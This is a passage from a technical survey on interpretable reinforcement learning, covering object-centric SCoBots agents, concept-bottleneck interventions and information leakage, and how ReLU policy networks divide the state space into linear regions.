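To see how much the agents depend on perfect object positions, Delfosse and colleagues made the extractor miss 5% of objects and added random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to each coordinate. The agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. The test covered the networks but not the distilled trees.

Decision trees may be more sensitive than networks to errors in object positions, because a network can respond a little less strongly when a value is near a boundary, while a tree switches to another branch. In Skiing, for instance, one printed decision to steer right depends on whether the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left flag. If each of two positions has an error of 3 pixels, the distance between them has an error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 pixels. A velocity computed from two successive positions has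 the same error, which can exceed the distance an object moves in one frame.

In another test, the agents received only the objects' own properties, without the relations. The trees did worse in six of the nine games, while the networks were noticeably affected only in Seaquest. This difference fits the explanation that a network, unlike a tree, can recompute a distance. The Seaquest result is puzzling because the guided agent's pruning list removed all its relations in that game, yet it still scored more than twice as much as the unguided agent.

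The fixed list of functions also limits what a tree can express. If a ball bounces off a wall before it reaches the paddle, neither its distance nor its velocity directly gives the point where it will arrive. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026), language models write the policy as a Python program that receives the same kind of object list. The design for Pong has a separate function that predicts the ball's path, including bounces, so a person can read the prediction apart from the paddle's response to it.

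### Learning to find the objects

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced the game's memory with a detector that learns from unlabelled images. It separates moving objects from the background, sorts them into classes with K-means and tracks them from frame to frame. They also replaced the tree with a set of if-then rules. These are the best results they obtained for rules with the learned detector, next to the other versions in the same configuration:

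| Game | Network, true positions | Network, learned detector | Rules, true positions | Rules, learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (maximum 21) | 19.0 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Boxing (maximum 100) | 93.0 | 65.0 | 91.2 | 51.8 |

Each figure is an average of only five episodes. The good Pong result did not carry over to the three other configurations tested, where the rules with the learned detector lost to the opponent on average. In Skiing, the detector misclassified many trees as the skier. No agent was trained on Skiing, because its main reward comes so late that even ordinary deep reinforcement learning struggles with it.

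The rules were also hard to read. Grandien and colleagues report that there were too many of them, that their conditions were long, and that several rules with different actions could apply to the same state, in which case the policy chose an action by vote. This version is the only one here that works from pixels to action without reading the game's memory, but it lost much of the readability that SCoBots were designed for.

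Detectors have improved since. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses large pretrained vision models that need only a few annotated frames. It compares two, SAM2 and Cutie. SAM2 is better at outlining objects in video, but agents scored higher with Cutie. According to the paper, SAM2's features may lose information about where an object is in the whole image. A detector's accuracy score is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy that uses it will perform. These agents use the objects inside a neural world model, so they don't provide a readable policy either.

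### Mazes and easier games

A list of objects and their positions can leave out things that matter in a game. In MsPacman, the player has to find a way through a maze, but a list of ghosts and dots doesn't include the walls. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a path-finding algorithm as a concept. Ordinary objects also need different properties in different tasks. For simulated table football, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has to add each figurine's rotation and how fast it is turning.

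An agent can nevertheless play well without seeing the walls. When Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues blacked out the maze in MsPacman, their agents scored 5,880, compared with 3,174 for agents that saw the full image. The maze is always the same, so the agent can memorise it. The weakness appears when the layout changes. In Riverraid, where the player flies along a river, agents with and without a view of the banks scored about 7,900. On a river with a different course, the agents that could see the banks scored 6,689 and the others 2,904. A readable policy that had memorised a maze could also mislead its readers, because its tree might attribute a left turn to a ghost 20 pixels away when the real reason is a wall that none of its concepts represent.

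Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on changes that should make a game easier. For example, all the cars stand still in one version of Freeway, a game about crossing a road, and one version of Kangaroo has no monkeys or coconuts. Across about 30 such variations of 17 games, SCoBots' performance dropped by 20% overall, the smallest drop of all the agents.

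A closer comparison used 15 games with one variation each. People who had practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the variation in 13 of the games. SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance in nine. Colour changes hardly affected them, as expected of agents that decide from positions, but most changes to how objects behave still caused large drops. The researchers chose variations in which most agents were already known to fail, so the results overstate how often an arbitrary change would harm performance.

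In Pong, a person read the tree, suspected a shortcut, and removed the object it relied on. The drops in the other games suggest that many more shortcuts remain in equally readable trees. To find them, a person has to read the right path and know which of its tests would stop working if the game changed.

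## Correcting concepts at run time, and information that leaks past them

Delfosse and colleagues had to retrain their Pong agent to stop it from following the opponent's paddle. A concept bottleneck also lets a person change a decision without retraining, by overwriting a concept value while the agent runs. If ĉ₁ to ĉ_k are the values that g predicts, replacing the i-th one with v gives

action = f(ĉ₁, …, ĉᵢ₋₁, v, ĉᵢ₊₁, …, ĉ_k)

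Nothing else in the policy changes. The replacement lasts for one time step, because g computes the value afresh from the next state.

People use interventions to correct a wrong concept value and to test what the agent would do if a fact were different. In DoorKey, the grid world with a locked door, Ye and colleagues show two situations in which changing only "door open" changes the agent's action. When Zabounidis and colleagues forced the Range concept to "close enough to tag", their robots became far more likely to tag. Pravetz used cluster overrides in Go to run the same kind of test on concepts without names.

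The answer to such a question describes the action head, not the environment. If we set "door open" to 1 when the door is closed, the other concept values still describe a room with a closed door. That combination may never have occurred in training, so the action head's response could be arbitrary.

The right number to write is also not always obvious. If f receives raw scores rather than probabilities, no finite score corresponds to certainty. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes the usual workaround, which comes from Koh and colleagues. It sets a concept to "true" by writing the 95th percentile of the scores that g normally produces for that concept, and to "false" by writing the 5th percentile.

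### Corrections in simulation

Ye and colleagues tested interventions by corrupting the concept values of policies trained with LICORICE. In CartPole, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every value. In Boxing, DoorKey and the grid world with moving obstacles, they changed each concept at random 20% of the time. Then they restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the concept whose correction alone raised reward the most. Reward fell sharply under the noise and recovered as they restored more concepts.

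This order favours a quick recovery, because it relies on knowing in advance which corrections help most. The CartPole noise was also severe. If the pole's angle was in radians, as in Gymnasium's version, noise of 0.2 is about 11.5 degrees, and the episode ends when the pole tilts past 12 degrees.

Raman and colleagues asked whether the concepts chosen by DRS make corrections more useful. They cut short the training of both policies and concept predictors, so that there would be errors to correct, and then supplied the true values for a random half of the concepts. After correction, the policies with DRS concepts earned more than those with any other selection method:

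| Environment | DRS's lead after correction |
|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 87% |
| CartPole | 40% |
| Pong | 4% |
| Boxing | 0.5% |

These figures compare selection methods, so they don't show how much reward the corrections added. DRS also had the highest reward before the corrections, so part of its lead may have carried over. DRS-log, the variant that accounts for inaccurate predictors, sometimes did worse after correction. Raman and colleagues explain that it chooses concepts to suit the predictors' original accuracies, which no longer apply once some values are perfect.

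They also prove that a concept set with a smaller abstraction error ε earns at least as much reward at every level of correction. The proof assumes that a smaller ε never means less reward when all concepts are perfect, and that a set that does better than another at some accuracy still does better at lower accuracy. The results on Pong are hard to reconcile with the second assumption, because the DRS concepts did poorly there with perfect values and best with learned predictors.

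In both studies, a program took the corrections from the ground truth, and the researchers had deliberately weakened the policy or its concepts. The results show that the action head chooses better actions when given better inputs, but not that a person watching the agent would notice a wrong value in time to fix it.

### Corrections on real robots

The concept predictor g was much less accurate on Zabounidis and colleagues' real tag-playing robots than in the simulator, so the errors did not have to be added artificially. At every time step, a program replaced the predicted values of some or all of the five kinds of concept with their true values.

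| Concepts corrected | Win rate in simulation | Win rate on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| Range, Strategy, Target | 84% | 20% |
| Orientation, Position | 78% | 80% |
| All except Strategy | 81% | 60% |
| All five | 84% | 95% |

With every concept corrected, the robots won 19 of 20 games, so the move had caused most of its errors in g, and the action head still worked. This is the strongest evidence that interventions can restore a policy's performance.

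Partial corrections were less reliable. Robots won 12 of 20 games with four kinds of concept corrected, and 16 of 20 with two. The difference could be chance, but Zabounidis and colleagues report a mechanism. Correcting Range and Target increased the errors in Strategy, which was still uncorrected. Presumably the corrected robots moved differently, so g received observations that it handled less well. In an image classifier, correcting one concept cannot worsen the prediction of another in this way, because the picture stays the same.

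The corrections relied on a motion-capture system that tracked every robot. Engineers who have such a system at run time could connect it directly to the action head and do without g. Interventions are more useful when a person can check a few facts that the sensors get wrong.

### How one probability can carry two facts

A correction works as intended only if a concept value means what its name says. Suppose a door is open, but the image is unclear and g would give "door open" a probability of 0.60. The concept list doesn't include which side the key is on. During joint training, g could learn to return 0.62 when the key is on the left and 0.58 when it is on the right. If the action head's score for turning left exceeds its score for turning right by 100·(p − 0.60), where p is the value g returns, the difference is 2 or −2. The agent then turns left with a probability of 88% when the key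 is on the left and 12% when it is on the right, so it usually heads for the key. A person reading the concept value learns only that the door is probably open.

Joint training favors this code because it barely raises the concept loss and gives the agent a faster route to the key. The average concept loss is 0.5114 with the two values and 0.5108 with a constant 0.60, a difference of 0.0006. Even at λ = 10, the penalty is only 0.006. The concept's measured accuracy doesn't change, because both values count as "open".

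Now suppose a person checks the door and sets the value to 1. The difference between the scores jumps to 40, and the agent turns left regardless of where the key is. The new value is correct, but setting it removed information that the policy was using.

Rounding concept values to 0 or 1 before they reach f would remove the code, since 0.62 and 0.58 both become 1. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, treat such hard concepts as free of leakage provided that g also learns separately from the task. With hard concepts, the agent would have to find the key without help from the concept layer, and f would no longer receive information about how certain g's predictions are. Numerical concepts are harder to treat this way, because a CartPole policy that receives only the direction of the pole's lean has no information about the size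 of the angle.

Holding g fixed while f learns, as LICORICE does, stops reward from training g to encode extra information in its probabilities. However, f can still exploit information that leaks into them by accident. If glare makes open doors look less open whenever the key is on the right, g will assign open doors a different probability depending on where the key is, and f can use that difference.

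*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the early evidence of leakage to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to show that a concept predictor can be accurate while relying on features that don't belong to its concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that an output predictor can use probabilities or raw scores to recover information about other concepts or the target.

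Almudévar and colleagues attribute the leakage to the concept loss, which requires each value to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalise extra information. In the worst case, a value could encode the whole input and still satisfy the loss. They add a term that pulls every value towards a fixed point for its concept, +3 for true and −3 for false, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Probabilities of 0.62 and 0.58 are only 0.17 apart as raw scores, so this noise would hide most of the difference. The fixed points also provide the number to write in an intervention. In a policy, though, the noise would make the actions more random.

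### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues score leakage by comparing what a predicted concept value reveals about the target with what the true value reveals:

leakage of concept i = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty in the target y, and the mutual information I measures how much that uncertainty falls once the concept value is known. If y is the side on which the key lies, it can be determined exactly from the predicted probability but not inferred at all from the true state of the door, so the score is 1, the maximum. A companion score measures how much extra information concept values carry about each other.

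Leakage can be invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic images, and both got every concept and every answer right. They then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones and compared each model with an output predictor trained on true concepts. One model matched that predictor's accuracy, but the other, which had a smaller λ, was 67 percentage points less accurate. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this accuracy gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The score stayed close to zero for hard concepts.

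They also looked for causes of leakage. A small λ increased it, but a larger λ never eliminated it. Removing relevant concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear output predictor for a non-linear task increased it in 7 of 9.

The last result matters for readable policies because a linear action head is the easiest kind to read, but a weighted sum can't express a rule such as "exactly one of these two doors is open". If the task needs that rule, joint training can make the concept values encode it, which keeps the formula simple but means its inputs no longer match their names.

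*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the picture or its class. A model that classifies images by the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. Models that took their concept scores from CLIP, a network that compares images with text, leaked a lot of information.

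In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built synthetic datasets with known true rules. In one, a model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into two types according to their body parts. An ordinary network got 88% right. A bottleneck with the correct list of concepts got 84.5%, and 92% once all its concepts were corrected.

When the concept list covered only six of the ten foot shapes, the bottleneck model reached 85.7% accuracy after full correction, still below the ordinary network. Intervention can't correct a concept that isn't on the list, and the model was right on 77% of robots with an unlisted foot shape, compared with 92% of the others.

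With concept labels from CLIP, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% when Skirzyński and colleagues corrected every predicted concept to its true value. Part of the reason could have been that CLIP's labels meant something different from the true ones. To check, they rounded each of the model's own predictions to yes or no instead. Rounding changes no answer, since a door with a 0.62 probability of being open still counts as open, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount. The models had been relying on information in the exact probabilities.

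The source of the corrections also matters. A simulated expert and a language model were each right about roughly 80% of the concepts, but the expert's corrections recovered 42% of the gain available from perfect corrections, while the language model's recovered only 11%. The language model was guessing whether the robots had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

### A deliberate bypass

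Some designers deliberately let extra information bypass the concepts. The weaker of the two tag-playing designs from Zabounidis and colleagues has only three kinds of concept. It also has a residual channel, which carries unnamed numbers from g's hidden layers directly to the action head. With two robots per team, the action head receives 9 concept outputs and 23 unnamed numbers. With five, it receives 18 concept outputs and 78 unnamed numbers.

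To keep the residual from duplicating the concepts, the researchers apply whitening, a linear transformation that removes correlations between the numbers in the combined list. They stop the whitening early because full whitening destabilises training, so some correlation remains. Uncorrelated numbers can still share information. For example, the signed angle to an opponent completely determines the size of that angle, but the two are uncorrelated if opponents are equally likely to be on the left and on the right.

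With a residual, two states with the same concept values can get different action probabilities, so the concept values no longer account for the whole decision. An intervention still shows how the action changes when one concept changes and the residual stays fixed.

On the real robots, correcting the residual policy's concepts lowered its win rate from 10% to 0%. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that a larger residual makes corrections less effective, because nobody can correct the errors inside it. Their experiment does not isolate this effect, because the residual policy had no Orientation or Position concepts to correct, and correcting only the other three kinds did not improve the full bottleneck either.

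Concept vectors can carry information beyond the concepts they represent, even without a separate channel. Each concept blends a "present" vector with an "absent" one in the slots that Sun and colleagues built for teams of agents and in Balloch's world model. Parisini and colleagues studied image classifiers that blend vectors this way and found extra information about the target in the vectors at every setting they tried. Stronger concept training increased the information the vectors carried about other concepts. In earlier work on the bird photographs, removing up to 90% of the concepts left the accuracy of such a classifier almost unchanged, so its accuracy evidently did not come from the named concepts.

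### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is often worth having, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a strict bottleneck cannot be accurate when something important is missing. He calls leakage benign if it supplies the information that the concepts lack and if each concept's own information stays in the part of the layer that an intervention overwrites. To encourage this, he adds a loss that measures the model's error when all its concepts are set to their true values.

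He tested the idea on the birds with only 22 concepts. A bottleneck trained independently, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the species. A model with 500 additional unnamed values and the new loss identified 73.3%, predicted the concepts about as well, and became more accurate when he corrected them. He then compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, the models shared 4.3 of these, nearly as many as two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. When the larger model was trained without the new loss, they shared only 2.0.

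He adds that a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either, but this confuses two kinds of explanation. Although the 22 concepts don't explain why a bird belongs to its species, they fully explain why a strict bottleneck chose the species it did, even when it chose wrongly, and that is the explanation someone needs when investigating a machine's mistake.

The two conditions also turned out to be too weak. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that correcting a concept can do any amount of harm even when both conditions hold almost exactly. For example, suppose a residual value signals that g is probably wrong about the door, and f has learned to reverse the concept whenever that signal is on. If a person corrects the concept, the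 signal stays on, and f reverses the correct value.

People rarely have time to check every concept, so Verghese and colleagues also studied what happens when only some are corrected. They drew up 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, trained models with a residual channel on each list, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting every concept helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average error rose above its starting level at some point. Corrections did more harm when the list described the species less completely.

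To remedy this, they add another loss term that penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept raises its error. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase in error from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. An order counts as harmful however small the increase, so most of the remaining harm is slight.

### What has been tested on policies

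Experiments on policies, both in simulation and on real robots, have repeated the finding that true concept values can restore lost performance. The evidence that partial corrections can do harm comes from the robot experiment, which had 20 games per setting. The leakage scores, the shuffled-label test and the two loss terms come from work on classifiers, and the main intervention experiments by Ye, Raman, Zabounidis and their colleagues did not measure leakage.

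Some of the tools need changes before they apply to a policy. The score from Parisini and colleagues requires a correct answer y for each input, which reinforcement learning doesn't supply. If the policy is distilled from an expert, the expert's action could serve as y, both in the score and in the loss that penalises harmful corrections. The score would still depend on which states the policy visits.

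The rounding test needs no labels. Engineers can round each predicted probability to 0 or 1 while the agent runs and measure the change in reward. A large drop would mean that the policy relies on more than yes-or-no answers, but this could be harmless, since it is sensible for the agent to slow down when g gives an obstacle a probability near 0.5. To check whether the probabilities also carry hidden information, engineers could take states in which the door is equally easy to see and test whether the probability of "door open" predicts where the key is.

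## How a ReLU network divides the state space into linear regions

The tests in the previous section change an action head's inputs and observe the resulting action. If the action head is a ReLU network, a person can also write out its arithmetic exactly. The same is true of a ReLU policy without a concept bottleneck, but in both cases the number of formulas makes this difficult.

### One formula for each activation pattern

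A hidden unit in a ReLU network outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The unit is on if z is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern lists which hidden units are on and which are off, usually as a string of ones and zeros.

Take a network with one hidden layer. The weights W₁ and constants b₁ turn the state s into the hidden units' sums, and W₂ and b₂ turn the units' outputs into action scores. Let D be a matrix with the activation pattern on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by D keeps the sums of the units that are on and erases the rest, so the network's output is

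W₂D(W₁s + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)s + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

In the linear formula for region r, the first bracket is the matrix W_r and the second is the constant b_r. With two hidden layers, W_r becomes W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. For any number of layers, a fixed pattern makes W_r a product of fixed matrices, which is a single matrix.

The pattern also determines where the formula applies. Each first-layer unit contributes one linear inequality, z > 0 if it is on and z ≤ 0 if it is off, which holds on one side of a flat boundary. For a fixed first-layer pattern, the first layer's outputs are linear in s, so each second-layer unit also contributes a linear inequality in s. The same argument works for every later layer. The states that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have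 Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, use this layer-by-layer argument to prove convexity for any piecewise linear activation function.

The formulas for two neighbouring regions give the same action scores on the boundary between them, because a unit with z = 0 outputs 0 whether we call it on or off. The scores therefore change continuously across the boundary, although the coefficients jump.

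### A policy with two hidden units

Suppose the state consists of a cart's position x and velocity v, and an invented policy computes

h₁ = max(0, x + v)
h₂ = max(0, v − x)
score = 1 − h₁ − h₂

It pushes right if the score is positive and left otherwise. On a graph with x across and v upwards, the lines v = −x and v = x cut the plane into four wedges:

| Wedge | h₁ | h₂ | Inequalities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
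| Top | on | on | x + v > 0, v − x > 0 | 1 − 2v |
| Right | on | off | x + v > 0, v − x ≤ 0 | 1 − x − v |
| Left | off | on | x + v ≤ 0, v − x > 0 | 1 + x − v |
| Bottom | off | off | x + v ≤ 0, v − x ≤ 0 | 1 |

At the state (0.5, 0.2), x + v is 0.7 and v − x is −0.3, so h₁ is on and h₂ is off. The state lies in the right wedge, the score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the policy pushes right. Within this wedge, the policy switches to pushing left once x + v reaches 1, which is 0.3 above its value here.

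The decision boundary is the line where the score is zero. In the top wedge it is a horizontal segment at v = 0.5, from x = −0.5 to x = 0.5. From the right end of that segment, it slopes down through the right wedge along x + v = 1, passing through (1, 0) and continuing without end. The left side is a mirror image. The bottom wedge contains no boundary because the score there is always 1. The boundary looks like a roof with a flat top, and the policy pushes right everywhere below it.

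"Push right" therefore covers all of the bottom wedge and part of each of the other three. The linear region does not always determine the action, and one action can span many formulas. Unlike a linear region, which must be convex, a decision region can be non-convex. The region for "push left" is an example, because the policy pushes left at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) but right at (0, 0), halfway between them. "Push right" happens to have a shorter description than the table: v < 0.5, x + v < 1 and v − x < 1.

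A deeper network would bend its boundaries in the same way. If the score fed a third unit, h₃ = max(0, 1 − h₁ − h₂), that unit would switch between on and off at the roof, which is straight inside each wedge and bends where it crosses into another. The three units would produce seven regions rather than eight, because h₃ is always on in the bottom wedge, where h₁ and h₂ are both off.

Above the roof, h₃ outputs 0 in parts of three wedges. These parts count as three regions or one, depending on the definition. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six definitions in the literature that can give different totals. One of their examples, a network with six hidden units, has seven regions if every activation pattern counts, five if regions must have area (which rules out a single line, for example),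 and three if connected pieces with the same formula count as one. For most weights the difference is small. Hanin and Rolnick show that most activation patterns in a typical network have their own formula.

### How many regions there can be

Each pattern gives at most one region, so a network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, point out. With a single hidden layer the true maximum is usually far lower, because a limited number of flat boundaries can cut a space into only so many pieces. For n units and d inputs it is

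C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. Two units and two inputs give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the table. With CartPole's four inputs, 128 units in one layer give at most 11 million regions, whereas 2¹²⁸ is about 3 × 10³⁸.

Extra layers raise the maximum number of linear regions because a layer can fold its input, sending different parts of it to the same output. For example, two units can compute 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. Both halves of the interval produce the same values, so any pattern the next layer computes from them appears in each half. Ten such layers, with 20 units in total, produce 1,024 straight pieces between 0 and 1, whereas a single layer of 20 units produces at most 21.

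Montúfar and colleagues use folding to prove that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. By their theorem, a network with four inputs and two layers of 64 units has at least 44.5 billion regions for some choice of weights, about 4,000 times the maximum for one layer of 128 units.

Weights like these have to be carefully coordinated, and training rarely produces them. Hanin and Rolnick study the average number of regions in networks with random weights. Their estimate is

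number of regions ≈ Nᵈ / d!

and it doesn't depend on how the N units are arranged in layers. For 128 units and four inputs, it gives about 11 million again.

With one input, a new region begins wherever some unit's sum crosses zero. A single unit can create many regions only if its sum rises and falls many times, crossing zero each time. Random weights rarely produce this pattern, so each unit contributes roughly one crossing along a line.

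The proof assumes that the network's slopes stay moderate and its constants don't cluster too closely. Training doesn't guarantee either condition, so Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks and counted their regions. For three layers of 32 units, the estimate is 96 regions along a line and 4,608 in a plane. The counts stayed within a small multiple of these estimates throughout training, even when the networks were trained to memorise random labels, a task in which extra regions would help.

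Even "surprisingly few" regions can be far too many to read. The number of inputs is the exponent in the estimate, and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, has 17 inputs. A policy with 128 hidden units would have roughly 10²¹ regions. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard for a network with one hidden layer, which means that no known method can do it in polynomial time for every such network. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard.

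### Regions along an agent's path

An agent passes through only some of these regions. In a student project, Cohan (2021) plotted them for a toy task in which an agent starts at position 0 and has to reach position 100 by choosing its acceleration. In the part of the state space she plotted, a briefly trained policy with two layers of four units had 14 regions, and the agent visited nine of them. The regions also looked smaller near the goal and along the agent's path, which would make sense because smaller regions allow finer control where the agent needs it.

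Cohan, Kim and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) on four simulated locomotion tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer. They used PPO to train policies with 18 network shapes, with one to four layers and 32 to 192 hidden units. They trained each shape with five random seeds, for two million time steps per policy. All the shapes were large enough to earn nearly the best known reward.

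Their count is exact. They join each state on the agent's path to the next with a straight line, and write a point on this line as (1 − u)·s_old + u·s_new, with u running from 0 to 1. Then they go through the network layer by layer:

1. Along the line, the sum of a first-layer unit is a linear function of u, so it crosses zero at most once. Solve for that value of u.
2. Cut the line at all these values. On each piece, the first layer has a single pattern.
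3. On each piece, the sums of the second-layer units are also linear in u. Solve for their crossings and cut again.
4. Continue to the last hidden layer, and record the activation pattern of every piece.

Suppose the cart in the two-unit policy moves from (0.5, 0.2) to (−0.5, 0.2). At distance u along the line, x + v is 0.7 − u and v − x is u − 0.3, so h₂ switches on at u = 0.3 and h₁ switches off at u = 0.7. The line therefore crosses two boundaries and passes through three regions, from the right wedge through the top wedge to the left one. If the two ends were successive states, the method would still count the top wedge, even though the agent would never use that wedge's formula because it chooses actions only at the ends.

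To compare networks and paths of different sizes, Cohan and colleagues divide the number of crossings by the number of hidden units and by the length of the path. They measured this density throughout training along four kinds of path:

| Path | Change in density during training |
|---|---|
| Path of the fully trained policy, kept fixed | Rises by about 50% |
| Path of the policy as it currently is | Starts high, then falls |
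| Paths produced by random actions | Falls slightly |
| Straight lines through the origin | Stays roughly constant |

The fixed path gives the clearest comparison because only the network changes. A 50% rise is modest for policies that go from flailing to running, and it was about the same for all network shapes. An untrained agent hardly moves, so its current path is short and crosses few regions. As the agent learns to run, the path crosses more regions, but its length increases faster, so density along it falls.

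By the end of training, the fully trained policy's path and the random paths had densities of linear regions in the same range. This contradicts the impression from the 2021 plots that regions concentrate where the agent goes. The later result is stronger because it comes from realistic tasks and an exact count, whereas the 2021 project found regions by sampling points. According to *AffineLens* (2026), uniform sampling becomes exponentially worse at finding small regions as the number of inputs grows.

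Cohan and colleagues conclude that training improves a policy mainly by adjusting its existing formulas, without adding many new ones along the policy's path. Straight lines through the origin crossed about one region boundary per hidden unit, as expected from Hanin and Rolnick's work. Deeper networks had slightly denser regions than shallower ones with the same number of units.

Most of these patterns also appeared in policies trained with SAC, although their densities dropped sharply early in training before rising again. LunarLander, a landing task without a repeating gait, showed a similar gradual rise. Networks trained by behaviour cloning to copy a finished HalfCheetah policy showed no general rise, and they had fewer crossings and lower densities than the PPO policies. This is mildly encouraging for distillation, but the clones' paths were also much shorter, which accounts for some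 of the difference in crossings.

The study covers mostly locomotion and only two reinforcement learning algorithms, each with its own standard starting weights. Cohan and colleagues warn that the starting weights strongly affect the regions. They also report average densities, which could hide a few places on the path where regions are much finer.

### A new formula at almost every step

For someone reading a policy, the formulas that choose actions matter more than the regions between time steps. In their work on piecewise linear policies, Wabartha and Pineau counted the linear formulas that a trained SAC policy used on Cheetah run, a task similar to HalfCheetah. It used about 950 different formulas over 1,000 steps. They call this policy small, but it has two hidden layers of 1,024 units each.

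The policy hardly ever reused a formula in this task, even though a running gait repeats. The HalfCheetah results help to explain why. In the networks that Cohan and colleagues plotted, the state crossed region boundaries roughly 10,000 to 50,000 times per episode, or 10 to 50 times per time step. When the robot returns to nearly the same posture in its next stride, a small difference in one joint is enough to put it in another region.

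Each formula computes six joint commands from 17 state variables, using 102 weights and six constants. Writing out the formulas for a single run would take about 100,000 numbers, and the next run would need mostly new formulas. A reader can still check one action exactly, but what they learn from the formula's coefficients may not apply a step later.

The policy's behaviour varies less than one might expect from the number of formulas. Crossing the boundary of one unit adds or removes only that unit's contribution. In the two-unit policy, going from the right wedge to the top one only subtracts v − x from the score. Wabartha and Pineau likewise note that the formulas share many underlying weights. Their count of 950 formulas does not measure how much the formulas differ. If many of them are nearly identical, a short approximate summary might be possible.

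Smaller networks use fewer formulas but get lower returns. Wabartha and Pineau trained SAC policies with one to three layers of 2 to 256 units on the same task. A policy needed at least 200 formulas per run to reach an average return of 700, so each formula still applied for only about five steps. Policies that used no more than 100 formulas barely exceeded 600, while larger policies reached about 800.

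They also tried penalising large weights, hoping that sparser networks would use fewer formulas. With the large network, one setting of the penalty left 917 formulas and a return of 815. A setting ten times as strong produced a single formula and a return of 0.8. No setting they tried gave a good compromise, and they concluded that shrinking a standard network is the wrong approach. Their alternative is an architecture in which the designer sets the number of formulas directly.

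Newer work has added little to these counts. *AffineLens* reviews research on how regions develop, and the only reinforcement learning study it cites there is the one from 2022. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts regions exactly along lines and reports that networks use fewer of them as tasks become more complex, but it does not study policy networks.

Other recent papers use the regions without listing them all. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) builds on the observation that a linear controller is enough to correct small disturbances near a stable gait. A ReLU policy can learn one such controller in each region, and the amount of data needed depends on the number of coefficients in the controller, not the size of the network. This could explain why a policy with so many regions can be learned from very little data, but it doesn't reduce the number of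 regions.

*Learning Transferable Policies from Action-free Time Series Through Dynamical Embeddings* (2026) puts the ReLU units in a learned model of the environment instead of the policy. With P units, the model has up to 2ᴾ regions, each with its own linear rule for how the state evolves. The researchers can use each rule to calculate where the system would come to rest and whether it would stay there. They can then check which regions the trained controller steers the system into. The linear rules are informative here because each one describes a recognisable kind of motion.

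### The network as a decision tree

Like the network in SCoBots, any ReLU policy has an exactly equivalent decision tree, but this does not necessarily make the policy readable. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, prove that they can convert a fully connected ReLU network with one output into a tree that gives the same output for every input. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) also converts neural network controllers into equivalent trees.

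The construction turns each hidden unit into a test of whether its sum is positive. For the two-unit policy, the tree is:

- Is x + v > 0?
  - Yes: is v − x > 0?
    - Yes: score = 1 − 2v
    - No: score = 1 − x − v
  - No: is v − x > 0?
    - Yes: score = 1 + x − v
    - No: score = 1

The four leaves are the four linear regions. In a deeper network, the tests for second-layer units have different coefficients on different branches, because each branch corresponds to a different first-layer pattern. These trees are called oblique because a test can use a weighted sum of several variables, whereas each test in a SCoBots tree compares one named quantity with a threshold.

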